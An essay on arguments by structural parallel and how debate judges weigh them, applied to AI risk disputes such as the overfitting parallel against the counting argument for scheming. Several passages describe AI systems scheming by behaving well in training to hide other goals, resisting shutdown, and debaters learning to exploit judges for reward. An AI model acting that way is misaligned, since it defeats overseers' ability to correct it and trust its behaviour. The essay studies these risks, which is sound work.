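# Arguments by Structural Parallel in AI Risk Debates, and How Well Judges Weigh Them

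## What is an argument by structural parallel, and who has to judge it?

An argument by structural parallel attacks or defends one argument by comparing it to a second argument of the same form whose conclusion people already reject or accept. If the two do share a form, people should judge the first as they judge the second. Such arguments are common in conversation and philosophy, and both sides use them in the dispute over whether advanced AI systems could escape human control. Some methods for supervising AI depend on a judge who hears two AI systems argue and picks a winner, and that judge has to weigh such parallels too.

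For example, Norman Podhoretz argued that marijuana leads to heroin in a substantial number of cases, because almost all heroin addicts had started with marijuana. *Logical Analogies* (Govier, 1985) quotes the philosopher Heidelberger's reply that almost all heroin addicts had also started by drinking water, so water must lead to heroin as well.

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Target argument (the one under attack or defence) | Nearly all heroin addicts smoked marijuana first, so marijuana leads to heroin |
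| Parallel argument | Nearly all heroin addicts drank water first, so water leads to heroin |
| Shared form, or structural parallel | Nearly everyone who ended at Y did X first, so X leads to Y |
| Known verdict | Water does not lead to heroin, so the reasoning fails here |
| Transferred verdict | The reasoning fails for marijuana too |

The transferred verdict applies only to the reasoning. Marijuana might still lead to heroin, but Podhoretz would need a better argument for it. Heidelberger didn't have to say where the fault lies, because a reader can see that something is wrong before working out what it is. In this case, Podhoretz started with heroin addicts and looked back at their past. He should have started with marijuana smokers and asked how many later took heroin, compared with similar people who never smoked marijuana.

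"Form" has a looser meaning here than in a logic class. Govier describes the technique as keeping the core of an argument and varying everything incidental to it, and the core may rest on ordinary words like "can adapt" or "is acceptable". In one of Govier's examples, defenders of group care for toddlers said that toddlers adapt to it. The British writer Penelope Leach answered that a thirteen-year-old girl who has to run the household after her mother's death adapts too, and nobody infers that the arrangement is good for her.

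The usual defence is to find a relevant difference, a feature that is present in only one case and changes whether the inference holds. Podhoretz might have answered that practically everybody drinks water, so drinking it cannot predict who will become an addict, while using marijuana perhaps can. That is a fair point about drugs, but the passage Heidelberger attacked doesn't compare addicts with people who are not addicts, so the answer mostly repairs the argument by adding that comparison.

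The same device can also support a claim, by telling someone that they already accept it in a similar case. Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion after rape is a famous example. Thomson asks you to imagine waking to find that a society of music lovers has kidnapped you and connected your kidneys to an unconscious violinist with a fatal kidney disease. She expects you to agree that you may disconnect yourself, and asks you to accept that a woman who is pregnant from rape may likewise have an abortion.

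Woods and Hudak (1989), in *By Parity of Reasoning*, treat an argument by structural parallel as an argument about arguments. It claims that two arguments are both good or both bad because they share the structure that makes them so. To test the claim, Woods and Hudak reduce Thomson's violinist story to its structure. One human being comes to depend on another for life, without the other's consent and for an indefinite time, and the other suffers a grave loss of movement, privacy and income. They conclude that the parallel fails as Thomson presents it, because a pregnancy has a known length and does not generally bring all those losses. A revised story might fit pregnancy better, but they doubt that it would still lead to the same verdict.

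### Three things it is not

A substantive analogy infers that two things alike in known respects are also alike in a further one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of meperidine, a synthetic compound that the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing on mice in 1934. It made their tails curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine, so Schaumann guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects. Tests on animals and then on people proved him right. The likeness between the drugs is the evidence, so a critic could weaken the inference by showing that they differ chemically. Heidelberger's reply doesn't depend on water being like marijuana, and anyone who objects that the two have almost nothing in common has mistaken it for a substantive analogy.

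A base rate is a frequency drawn from past cases. In an example from Woods and Hudak, someone who has seen many lobsters turn red in the pot expects the next one to do the same. The forecast is better when the lobsters are more numerous and more typical. A structural parallel does not work as a sample, so one case may be enough, and it may be imaginary, like the violinist.

A charge of double standards is a complaint that an opponent applies a test to one case but not to a similar one. If a reader had told Podhoretz that he never wrote against whisky, the complaint would be about his consistency, and his argument about marijuana could still be good even if the complaint were fair. Bowell (2023) describes "whataboutism" as a move that shifts attention from the case under discussion to an arguably similar one, or to the opponent, but allows that such moves are sometimes part of good arguments.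 They can be when the charge contains a parallel, as in "You accept this reasoning about whisky, where you know it fails", which criticizes the reasoning itself.

### The names in use

Several names refer to largely the same device. Govier calls it refutation by logical analogy, and Woods and Hudak call it parity of reasoning. *Refutation by Parallel Argument* (2008) uses a third name, and textbooks often call it "refutation by analogy". Pima Open's *Refutation by Analogy* gives an example in which a television star backed Donald Trump because he was a successful businessman with a reality show. A columnist replied by asking whether, by that logic, Hugh Hefner would make a worthy president.

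In the philosophy of religion, the classic example of a parody argument is the monk Gaunilo's reply to Anselm. Anselm had argued that God must exist because God is by definition the greatest conceivable being, and to exist is greater than not to exist. Gaunilo replaced God with a perfect island and used the same reasoning to "prove" that the island exists.

The most common name among people who argue about AI is "proving too much", the fault of an argument whose reasoning would equally establish something false. Mizrahi's *On Proving Too Much* traces the phrase through logic and rhetoric manuals of the 1850s. The blogger Scott Alexander recommended the tactic in Slate Star Codex's *Proving Too Much* (2013), with the example of a believer who says that nobody can be an atheist because nobody can disprove God. The same reasoning would show that nobody can disbelieve in Bigfoot. The phrase later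 became an entry in the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a site where AI safety researchers post their work. Alexander conceded to a commenter that, strictly, "proving too much" is the fault in the target argument, and the technique is pointing it out. "Parity of reasoning" is broader than the other names because it also covers supporting parallels.

### The dispute over AI risk

The claim in dispute is that people could lose control of advanced AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would have to be able to undermine human control and tend to do so, and people would have to deploy them in settings that gave them the opportunity.

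The propensity is the contested part. Somebody could instruct a system to evade control, but the more common worry is misalignment, a conflict between a system's goals and the intentions of the people who build or use it. Developers shape a model's goals by rewarding behaviour in training, and the model can learn something other than what they meant. In one experiment described in the report, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A far more capable system with a wrongly learned goal might give false information or resist shutdown, because being corrected or switched off would interfere with that goal.

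Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome. Others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Nothing on that scale has happened, so nobody can settle the question by counting past cases. The dispute resembles what Woods and Hudak call a stand-off, in which each party finds the other's premises irrelevant or question-begging. They think the way out is to find a case on which both parties already agree. Parallels are appealing because they can supply such a case. For instance, sceptics object that the usual argument for AI risk applies just as well to large corporations, which have not ended human control of the world.

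Much of the worry is about scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines AIs that scheme to gain power for themselves or for other AIs. It introduces the idea with a politician who claims to care about a voter's pet issue and a job candidate who claims to be thrilled by widgets. Carlsmith's basic reason for concern is that doing well in training may be a good strategy for gaining power, whatever the power is for. If so, a very wide variety of goals would lead a model to scheme, and so to perform well, while the non-scheming goals that produce good performance are much more specific. Training might therefore give a model a scheming goal, and tests of the model's motives might not reveal it, since a schemer would behave well on the tests.

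Carlsmith also gives reasons to think scheming is less likely: it may not help a model achieve its goals, and the extra reasoning it requires may reduce the model's performance, so that training selects against it. In 2023, Carlsmith put the overall probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human model that understands its own situation and is trained by ordinary methods. Critics have answered the comparison between the two sets of goals with their own parallel argument, based on how neural networks learn.

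### Debate and its judge

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set it out as a game:

1. Two AI debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who wins, under an instruction such as to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing.
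5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to win.

Their example is a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that your passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of attack and defence, not a full list of considerations. But if both debaters are strong, each will have chosen the best line available, so the result is also evidence about the lines they left out.

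The mathematical version replaces the judge with a quick checking procedure *H*. With no debaters, *H* can settle only the questions *q* that it can decide alone. With one AI system proposing an argument *x*, the test is whether some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) accept. With an opponent, the test is whether some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accept whatever reply *y* the opponent makes. As rounds are added, the set of questions that debate can settle grows to PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question. This result assumes perfect play and a judge who checks the last step correctly. Irving and colleagues offer the mathematical version as an analogy and base the practical case on the empirical claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

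In their version, the debaters choose their answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters usually assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, so that they can measure how often the judge finds the truth. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes this arrangement and contrasts it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can only question it. The judge is weaker than the debaters and may be a person or a smaller AI model. The choice of judge may matter, because in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helped human judges but brought weaker models no comparable gain in most settings.

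A judge's verdict can also be used as a reward label, the signal that training pushes a model to earn. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies this use. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain the danger in *Writeup*, an account of debate research at OpenAI in 2019. They argue that a physicist who is paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson will give lazy and incorrect answers. Debaters rewarded for winning will likewise learn whatever wins, including any kind of parallel their judges fall for.

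If judges overrate parallels, training will produce debaters who say "by that reasoning" whether or not the reasoning is the same. Parallels are easy to misuse this way because making one takes much less time than answering it. Alexander reports needing about five seconds to find one against an argument on abortion. Answering a parallel often requires drawing a fine distinction between the two cases, which one of Alexander's commenters pointed out an audience easily mistakes for evasion.

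Judges may also rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, a tendency called belief bias that worries Irving and colleagues. The forum post *Arguments that arguments prove too much often prove too much* describes a possible case. One writer had argued that saving infinitely many shrimp from torture is better than saving one person, and a commenter replied that the same reasoning applies to infinitely many electrons. Readers voted the reply up and the original heavily down, although the post's author thinks the two had much the same weakness. The author suspects that readers judged the arguments by which conclusions they liked. Votes on a single thread are weak evidence for that, since some readers may have thought the electron parallel was sound.

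Judges can also do damage by underrating parallels. Another of Alexander's commenters imagines someone who says that slavery is wrong because some masters beat their slaves. When told that the same reasoning would condemn marriage, since domestic violence exists, this person is outraged that anyone would compare slavery with marriage. The person has mistaken a structural parallel for a claim that the two are alike. If judges react that way, debaters will learn to leave out a sound form of refutation. Weak judges especially need it, because a good parallel shows that an argument fails without requiring them to follow the technical step at which it fails.

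An argument by structural parallel might help most against an obfuscated argument, a long argument containing an error that neither debater can locate. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues used, an argument stood if the opponent could not point to a flaw in it, even when the opponent knew there was one somewhere. The same rules let a debater object to an argument's overall structure or to its individual claims, with a limit of 250 characters for all the objections in a round, which is enough for Heidelberger's point about water.

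## When does a parallel argument refute its target?

A parallel argument does the most damage to a deductive argument, one whose author claims that the premises guarantee the conclusion. Finocchiaro, in *Arguments, Meta-arguments, and Metadialogues*, uses an example about Nevada. Someone reasons that Reno must be the state capital, because Las Vegas isn't, and if Reno is the capital then Las Vegas isn't. Both premises are true, but the capital is Carson City. A critic who knows nothing about Nevada can still refute the reasoning: New York must be the capital of the United States, because Boston isn't, and if New York is the capital then Boston isn't. Both arguments have this form:

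1. If R, then not L.
2. Not L.
3. Therefore R.

A form is valid if no argument of that form has true premises and a false conclusion. The New York argument has both, so the form is invalid. One such case is enough because the arguer claimed that the premises guarantee the conclusion.

### Copying the right form

The philosopher Gerald Massey pointed out a difficulty with this method, which is that every argument, however good, also fits some invalid form. For example, the argument "If it is raining, the street is wet; it is raining; therefore the street is wet" is valid, but it also fits the form "A, B, therefore C" if each statement is replaced by a single letter. "Paris is in France, seven is a prime number, therefore cats can fly" fits that form too, and it has true premises and a false conclusion. This parallel doesn't refute the argument about rain, because that argument relies on the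 word "if", which the critic's version of the form leaves out.

Massey's own example is less obvious: if God created something, then God created everything; God created everything; therefore God created something. This has the same form as the argument about Reno, so a critic might answer it with the New York parallel. But the conclusion follows from the second premise alone, since whatever is true of everything is true of something (assuming anything exists). The critic's parallel copies a form that the argument really has but misses the feature that makes the argument valid.

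Finocchiaro adopts a remedy from the logician Erik Krabbe. The critic must show that the target has a certain form, that the form is invalid, and that it captures the target's gist, meaning the feature its author relies on to make the conclusion follow.

Most real disputes about parallels are about the gist of the target argument. A critic can refute any argument by describing it too loosely, and a defender can unfairly protect one by packing so many details into its form that no other argument could share it. Logic alone can't settle which description is right, because that depends on which features the arguer was relying on, and arguers are often vague about this. The same question comes up when critics compare the case for scheming to an argument that neural networks should overfit, or memorise their training data.

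Woods and Hudak accept Massey's point but add that some valid arguments seem to owe their validity to what their words mean. It is hard, for example, to name a form that would explain why "This is red, therefore this is coloured" is valid. This makes it harder to show that an argument is invalid than to show that it is valid. A defender needs only one valid form that the argument fits, but a critic has to address the possibility that the argument is valid in some way that the chosen form leaves out.

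### Arguments that allow exceptions

Most arguments outside logic and mathematics are defeasible, meaning that the premises support the conclusion but further information could overturn it. The philosopher André Juthe gives a medical example in *Refutation by Parallel Argument*. A doctor concludes that Jane has measles because she has red spots and a fever. A critic replies that Tom had the same symptoms but had chickenpox. This parallel has true premises and a false conclusion, which would be enough to refute a deductive argument. It doesn't refute the doctor's argument, because the doctor never claimed that every patient with these symptoms has measles.

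To refute a defeasible argument, the critic has to show that premises of that kind give little or no support to conclusions of that kind. Another of Juthe's examples comes closer to doing so. Someone argues that moral principles probably don't exist, because even rational people can't agree on what they are. The critic answers that people also disagree about the exact heights of mountains, and nobody concludes that mountains have no height. The mountain case suggests that disagreement about the details of something is no reason to doubt that it exists, and doesn't look like just an exception to a generally good rule.

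The defender can still point out that surveyors can check one another's measurements and narrow their disagreement, while moral philosophers have no agreed way to do so. If that difference matters, the defender's argument was really about disagreement that no method can settle, and the critic needs a different parallel.

According to *Refutation by Parallel Argument*, the strength of a parallel depends on how clearly the two arguments match, how clearly the parallel's premises are true, and how clearly its conclusion is false. A parallel can do well on two of these and still be weak. For example, one argument for God's existence starts from the premise that life-sustaining conditions on Earth are probable if God exists and improbable otherwise. Its second premise is that we should accept whichever hypothesis makes the evidence more probable, and its conclusion is that we should accept that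 God exists. The philosopher James Fieser replied that the technology for building pyramids is probable if aliens visited Egypt and improbable otherwise, so by the same rule we should accept that aliens visited Egypt.

The wording matches line by line, and the conclusion is plainly false. But the premise that the Egyptians were unlikely to manage by themselves is doubtful, so a believer can reject it and keep the premise about life. A critic would do better with a shuffled deck of cards. Whatever order the cards end up in, that order was extremely improbable if the shuffle was fair and certain if a demon arranged the deck to come out that way, yet nobody should conclude that there was a demon. Both premises are now true, which makes it easier to see that the rule fails because it leaves out how plausible each hypothesis was before the evidence came in.

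### What the two arguments must share

Ordinary arguments rarely share anything as neat as "if R, then not L", and philosophers disagree about what they must have in common instead.

For Woods and Hudak, the structure that parallel arguments share is an abstract description that fits both arguments and explains why both succeed or both fail. They use the phrase "is a case of" to connect the details to the description. In Thomson's violinist story, sharing your kidneys is a case of vital dependency, and being unable to walk the dog is a case of impaired movement. Woods and Hudak call an analogy soft when the fit is a matter of degree or when part of the description has no match.

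Juthe thinks that two arguments can be parallel without having the same logical form, as long as each part that affects the merit of one argument has a counterpart in the other and the counterparts are related in the same way. For example, in parallel arguments about heights and principles, disagreement about heights corresponds to disagreement about principles, and the existence of heights to the existence of principles. The counterparts can be very different from each other. Juthe (2019), in *A Defense of Analogy Inference as Sui generis*, compares a Porsche that is fast because of its aerodynamic shape with a Chevrolet that is fast because of its strong engine. A shape and an engine have little in common, but each explains why its car is fast.

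In most cases the two accounts would lead to the same verdict, since anyone who can pair up the parts can usually find words that cover both members of each pair. The verdicts differ when nobody can state what the two arguments have in common. Juthe would still accept the parallel if the parts correspond, but Woods and Hudak would want the common description first.

Govier also treats a parallel as an argument about arguments. She compares recognizing the shared structure to seeing that a blue circle and a red circle have the same shape, which people can do without first drawing a colourless circle. Finocchiaro distinguishes whether the target is deductive from whether the argument about the target is deductive. Irving Copi, who wrote a standard logic textbook, classed the argument about the target as inductive. If Copi is right, a critic may be able to show only that a deductive argument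 is probably invalid, because it is only probable that the two arguments share a form.

*Argumentation by Analogy as a Comparison of Argumentative Relationships* (Alhambra, 2024) follows the argumentation theorist Hubert Marraud in separating two relations that a parallel can copy. One is the relation between a reason and the claim it supports. Edward Snowden, who leaked secret documents about American surveillance, copied this relation to answer people who don't mind surveillance because they have nothing to hide. He compared them to people who don't care about free speech because they have nothing to say.

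The other relation is between competing reasons. A Spanish cardinal, Antonio Cañizares, objected to research on a Covid-19 vaccine that used cells from aborted foetuses, because the foetuses had died immorally. The columnist Agapito López Villa asked him to imagine that a young person has just been executed and a patient needs the organs. López Villa expected the cardinal to allow the transplant even though the death was wrong, and so to allow the vaccine too. A critic could grant that the same considerations apply in both cases but deny that they have the same weights. For instance, the critic might think that vaccine research encourages further abortions, while a transplant doesn't encourage further executions.

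van Laar (2014), in *Arguments from parallel reasoning*, gives another parallel of this kind and looks at it as a move in a conversation. A proponent wants the Amsterdam police to use camera drones because they are cost-effective. The opponent agrees that they are, but worries about privacy. The proponent then points out that the opponent would accept cameras on satellites for their cost-effectiveness, despite the same worry. The proponent has built this argument out of something the opponent already accepts, and it has no force against a person who dislikes the satellites too. Van Laar asks when, if ever, such an indirect and possibly superficial way of arguing is correct. One reason to doubt it is that the opponent may have accepted the satellites without much thought, in which case the parallel may be a better reason to reconsider the satellites than to approve the drones.

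The purpose of the conversation also matters. Walton and Hyra (2018), in *Analogical Arguments in Persuasive and Deliberative Contexts*, distinguish conversations in which each party tries to persuade the other from those in which people try to decide what to do. They warn that a strong analogy from the first kind might lead somebody to act for the wrong reasons. The drone argument, for example, may be a fair way to press the opponent. But a city council deciding whether to buy the drones should care about how much they would reduce privacy, and the opponent's views on satellites are very weak evidence of that.

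Many theorists of argument attach a list of critical questions to each type of argument, as a test of whether a speaker has used it properly. Douglas Walton's questions for analogies are useful for judging parallels:

- Is the verdict on the familiar case correct?
- Are the two cases alike in the respects that the speaker mentions?
- Do they differ in some way that weakens the comparison?
- Is there another case, just as similar, with the opposite verdict?

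In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, Cleanthes argues that the world resembles a machine and so probably had a designer. Philo replies that the world also resembles a plant and so probably grew from a seed. If the two comparisons are about equally good, neither is convincing.

The philosopher Paul Bartha adds that an argument by analogy needs a clear link, in the familiar case, between the shared features and the result, and that the same link must be possible in the new case. To apply this test to a refutation, a judge can ask why the parallel argument fails. The argument that water leads to heroin fails for a reason that has nothing to do with water, so its failure also counts against the argument about marijuana. If a parallel argument fails only because of something peculiar to its own subject, a judge can infer nothing about the target from its failure.

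### Does the comparison reduce to deduction?

Philosophers also disagree about whether a parallel is a deductive argument in disguise. Bruce Waller thinks that many analogies are, and sets out the hidden argument like this:

1. We both agree about case *a*.
2. The most plausible reason for believing *a* is principle *C*.
3. *C* implies *b*.
4. Therefore, consistency requires us to accept *b*.

If Waller is right, a judge who is unsure about a parallel should ask for the principle and check whether it covers both cases. Walton and Hyra report Govier's reply that an audience who already accepted the principle would not need the analogy. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* reports a similar objection from Bartha to a different deductive account. He says the premise needed to complete the deduction is usually missing from what people already know. The exchange between Cleanthes and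 Philo seems to support this, since they compare worlds, machines and plants at length without ever agreeing on a principle about which complex things need a designer.

Botting (2017), in *The Cumulative Force of Analogies*, defends Waller by pointing out that the conclusion claims only that a person who accepts *a* because of *C* must also accept *b*. It doesn't claim that *b* is true, and the person could equally well stop accepting *a*. Botting (2021), in *Deductive analogy defended*, gives the example of someone who believes in God because they were taught to from a very young age, and who was taught at the same age that white people are superior. The reason supports both beliefs equally, so relying on it for one and ignoring it for the other is inconsistent.

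Juthe objects that the inference in Waller's version doesn't need the comparison, because *b* follows from *C* whether or not anybody compares it with *a*. Mentioning *a* doesn't turn a deduction into an analogy, just as having to mention bananas doesn't make "This fruit is a banana, bananas are healthy, so this fruit is healthy" a distinct kind of argument. Botting answers that Juthe has dropped the references to agreement and consistency, which were the point of Waller's version. Botting also thinks that anyone who proposes a new kind of inference bears the burden of proof, and that Juthe assumes what he needs to prove when he treats the comparison as the basis of the inference.

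Botting and Juthe agree on the point that matters most to a judge, which is that a parallel can be more or less convincing. Waller's version doesn't allow for this, because consistency either requires something or it doesn't. Yet a second good analogy seems to add force to the first. Botting gives up the deductive account for this reason and concludes that analogies work like evidence that confirms a hypothesis. Juthe takes the same fact as a further reason to treat analogy as an inference of its own kind. On either view, a judge who treats every parallel as all or nothing is mistaken.

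### How a defender can reply

Waller's version still describes the defender's options well. Someone who accepts the target argument but rejects the parallel argument has to explain how the two arguments differ, accept the parallel's conclusion, or dispute the critic's claim that the conclusion is false.

People usually respond to a parallel argument by looking for a relevant difference between the two cases. In an example that Woods and Hudak discuss, a father gives pocket money to his son Bobby, and a neighbour says that he should give some to his other son, Billy. It would be silly for the father to answer that Billy has a different name, but he could reasonably answer that Billy has been naughty, because the neighbour was assuming that the boys deserved the same treatment. A judge can test whether a proposed difference matters by imagining the parallel case without it and checking whether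 the verdict changes. Billy's naughtiness matters if it would no longer be right to give Bobby the money had he been naughty too.

Defenders often skip this step and say only that the two cases are "not the same thing", which is true of any two cases. *Refutation by Parallel Argument* describes a Swedish newspaper editorial against a plan to expand government monitoring of internet use. Its writer asked readers who saw privacy only as an obstacle to catching criminals why they lock the door when they use the toilet. A supporter of the plan could reply that a toilet is nothing like the internet, but this is a good reply only if the supporter can explain why a person with nothing to hide may object to being watched in one place and not in the other. Audiences may accept the reply without that explanation, and Whaley's research suggests that they can also think less of a person who uses a mocking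 parallel.

Another option is to accept the unwelcome conclusion, which philosophers call biting the bullet. Juthe imagines someone who opposes active euthanasia because nobody can be certain that a patient would never again find life worth living. A critic replies that the same reasoning forbids doctors to let a patient die by withholding treatment. The speaker had approved of withholding treatment, but can now oppose both. This isn't dishonest, but whether it is wise depends on whether the speaker is more confident in the original argument or in the belief it threatens. Hardly anyone could be confident enough in an argument to accept a conclusion like "water leads to heroin".

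A defender may also deny that the parallel's conclusion is false. Suppose someone argues that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. A critic replies that this is like arguing that driving without a seat belt should be legal because it is no more dangerous than hang gliding, which is legal. The critic is assuming that the speaker supports seat-belt laws. A libertarian who already opposed those laws can accept the parallel's conclusion, so the critic has to find a parallel whose conclusion they both reject. When a third person is judging, the critic can appeal to what the judge believes, or to evidence that the conclusion is false, even if the defender accepts it.

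A successful reply to a parallel argument defeats the objection but adds no support for the target argument. If Billy has been naughty, the neighbour's comparison fails, but that doesn't show that the father was right to give Bobby anything.

### Knowing that something is wrong without knowing where

A parallel can show that an argument fails without showing which step is at fault. *Refutation by Parallel Argument* illustrates this with an argument for God's existence that Henry Sidgwick stated but did not endorse. Its first two premises are that what I have most reason to do is always what will make me happiest in the long run, and that it is also always what morality requires. The third is that without a moral government of the universe, my long-run happiness and morality would sometimes require different actions. The conclusion is that the universe has a moral government, and therefore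 a god or something like one.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that the conclusion of Sidgwick's argument followed from its premises, but he rejected it anyway. He compared the argument to a general's reasoning. The general reasons that if the enemy is advancing in overwhelming strength, his army will be wiped out unless it withdraws. The army must not be wiped out, but it must not withdraw either, because that would let down its allies. He concludes that the enemy is not advancing in overwhelming strength.

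Readers can see that the general's argument fails even if they can't say what rule he has broken. Juthe thinks that both arguments depend on a hidden premise, that what it is rational to do can determine what the facts are. The fault could also lie in the stated premises. The general can't know that he can meet both of his obligations until he knows how strong the enemy is. Likewise, nobody can know that the same action always serves both happiness and morality without first knowing whether something arranges the world that way. Mackie's comparison works without a choice between these diagnoses.

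Some parallels do show where the target argument goes wrong. The philosopher Richard Swinburne argued for the existence of souls from two premises: that it is possible for me to go on existing without any of my present physical matter, and that, necessarily, if I did so I would have a soul. Ted Sider answered that it is possible for Bill Clinton to be a bachelor, and that, necessarily, if he were a bachelor he would be unmarried. It doesn't follow that Clinton is unmarried. In this simpler case, most readers will notice that the argument infers what is actually true from what is only possible.

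Other parallels show a fault in both arguments at once. Suppose a materialist, who believes that only matter exists, argues that anyone who adds a claim to ordinary experience bears the burden of proof, so people who believe in something more than matter must bear it. An opponent replies that the materialist also adds a claim by saying that nothing more exists. The same rule then puts the burden on both sides. If only one side can bear it, either the rule is faulty or one side has misapplied it, but the parallel doesn't show which.

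Critics usually do better to name the fault when they can. The Swedish editorial could have attacked the general premise that people with nothing to hide have no reason to object to being watched, using the toilet door as an exception. Juthe recommends this approach against an evasive opponent, who then has to state a better premise and can't just complain about the comparison. Naming the fault also tells the defender what to repair. If the critic can't name it, the judge has to rely entirely on the claim that the two arguments share a pattern.

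### How much one failure should count

A simple calculation shows how much a parallel should move a judge. Suppose that the target's pattern of reasoning is either reliable, so that arguments of that pattern have true conclusions 90 per cent of the time, or uninformative, so that they have true conclusions only 50 per cent of the time. The judge thinks that these are equally likely. If *r* is the probability that the pattern is reliable, the probability that the target's conclusion is true is

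0.9*r* + 0.5(1 − *r*) = 0.5 + 0.4*r*

With *r* at 0.5, the conclusion starts at 0.70.

A critic now presents an argument with the same pattern and a false conclusion, which the critic came across at random. A reliable pattern leads to a false conclusion 10 per cent of the time, and an uninformative one does so 50 per cent of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the new value of *r* is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1/6

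The target's conclusion therefore falls to about 0.57.

That assumes the two arguments definitely share the pattern. Suppose the judge gives this a probability of only 0.6. If they don't share it, the failure is irrelevant and the conclusion's probability stays at 0.70. The average of the two results, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, is 0.62.

Critics also usually search for parallels rather than coming across them at random. Suppose that this critic searched ten cases and reports only that at least one of them failed. The probability that a reliable pattern would fail at least once in ten cases is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. An uninformative pattern would almost certainly do so. The report is therefore weak evidence, and the judge's probability for the conclusion falls only to 0.66. If the judge is also unsure whether the arguments share the pattern, it falls only to 0.67.

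| What the judge learns | Probability that the target's pattern is reliable | Probability that its conclusion is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| One failure, met at random | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| One failure, met at random, with a 0.6 chance of a shared pattern | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| At least one failure in ten cases searched | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| At least one failure in ten cases searched, with a 0.6 chance of a shared pattern | 0.44 | 0.67 |

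The numbers are invented, but the example explains several things the philosophers noticed. A second failure, also found at random and certain to share the pattern, would lower the conclusion's probability from 0.57 to about 0.52, so further parallels do add force. No number of failures could push it below 0.50, because at most they can show that the argument gives no support.

The calculation also explains why logicians don't ask how a critic found a counterexample. Suppose a reliable pattern never failed, like a valid deductive form. The conclusion's probability would start at 0.75, and one failure would lower it to 0.50 whether the critic had searched one case or a million. If the judge were only 60 per cent sure that the two arguments shared a pattern, the probability would fall to 0.60. How the critic chose the case therefore matters for defeasible arguments but not for deductive ones,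 where the only question is whether the critic has copied the right form.

A parallel therefore usually deserves partial weight. A judge errs by rejecting the target argument after one vivid failure, or by ignoring the failure because the two cases aren't identical. When two AI systems debate, the judge should assume that each has searched for the most damaging case, since each is trying to win. The cases a critic leaves out can even reverse the verdict. If the judge saw all ten cases and exactly one had failed, the conclusion's probability would rise from 0.70 to 0.89, because an uninformative pattern would produce exactly one failure in ten only about 1 per cent of the time. The opposing debater has a reason to mention the nine successes that the critic has no reason to mention.

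## Does the overfitting parallel refute the counting argument for scheming?

The best-known parallel argument in the dispute over AI risk is an objection to a counting argument, an inference from "more possible outcomes have property X" to "the outcome will probably have property X". Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming discusses such an argument about the goals an AI might acquire in training. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that by the same reasoning neural networks should memorise their training examples and fail on everything else. Networks usually don't, so Belrose and Pope conclude that the reasoning is bad.

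Carlsmith asks which goals a model probably has if it understands that it is in training and earns high reward. The argument relies on the premise that doing well in training could serve almost any long-term goal.

Training here means gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, to reduce its errors on the training examples. A network overfits when it does well on those examples and badly on new ones, and it generalises when it does well on both. The two arguments match line by line:

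| Step | Target argument | Parallel argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Without scheming, a model needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward | To generalise, a network has to compute a fairly specific function |
| 2 | A schemer can earn high reward with almost any long-term goal | An overfitting network can do almost anything on new examples |
| 3 | So more schemers than non-schemers earn high reward | So more overfitting networks than generalising ones fit the training data |
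| 4 | Other things equal, expect training to produce a schemer | Other things equal, expect training to produce a network that overfits |

This is the strict version of Carlsmith's argument, and one commenter on the post noted that the report explains it without endorsing it. Carlsmith finds a "hazy" version more convincing. In this version, there seem to be lots of ways for a model to be a schemer and still earn high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is reason to think that training avoids schemers. Carlsmith admits that this is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope offer a hazy parallel, in which there seem to be lots of ways to overfit and still do well in training, so overfitting deserves substantial weight too.

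We should judge the strict and hazy versions of the counting argument separately, because the strict version is meant to show that training will probably produce a schemer, while the hazy version is meant to show only that nobody should dismiss the idea.

### Do networks overfit?

Many researchers once believed the parallel's conclusion and expected any model with more parameters than training examples to overfit. Belrose and Pope cite a popular 2006 textbook, *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, that illustrates the danger with curve fitting. If a formula has enough adjustable terms, infinitely many versions pass exactly through every data point, and almost all of them are far off everywhere else.

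Their main example is a network that Caballero and colleagues trained in 2022 to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, but the training data contained only 992 solved problems. The number of functions that assign one of these sums to every pair and get all 992 problems right is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008, which has about 430 million digits. Only one of those functions is addition. One drawn at random would get about 5,000 of the nearly 100 million remaining problems right, yet the trained network generalised to problems it hadn't seen.

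Larger networks can represent more functions, most of them useless, so a counting argument would also lead you to expect larger networks to generalise worse. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones and never worse, at least when researchers scale the training settings properly.

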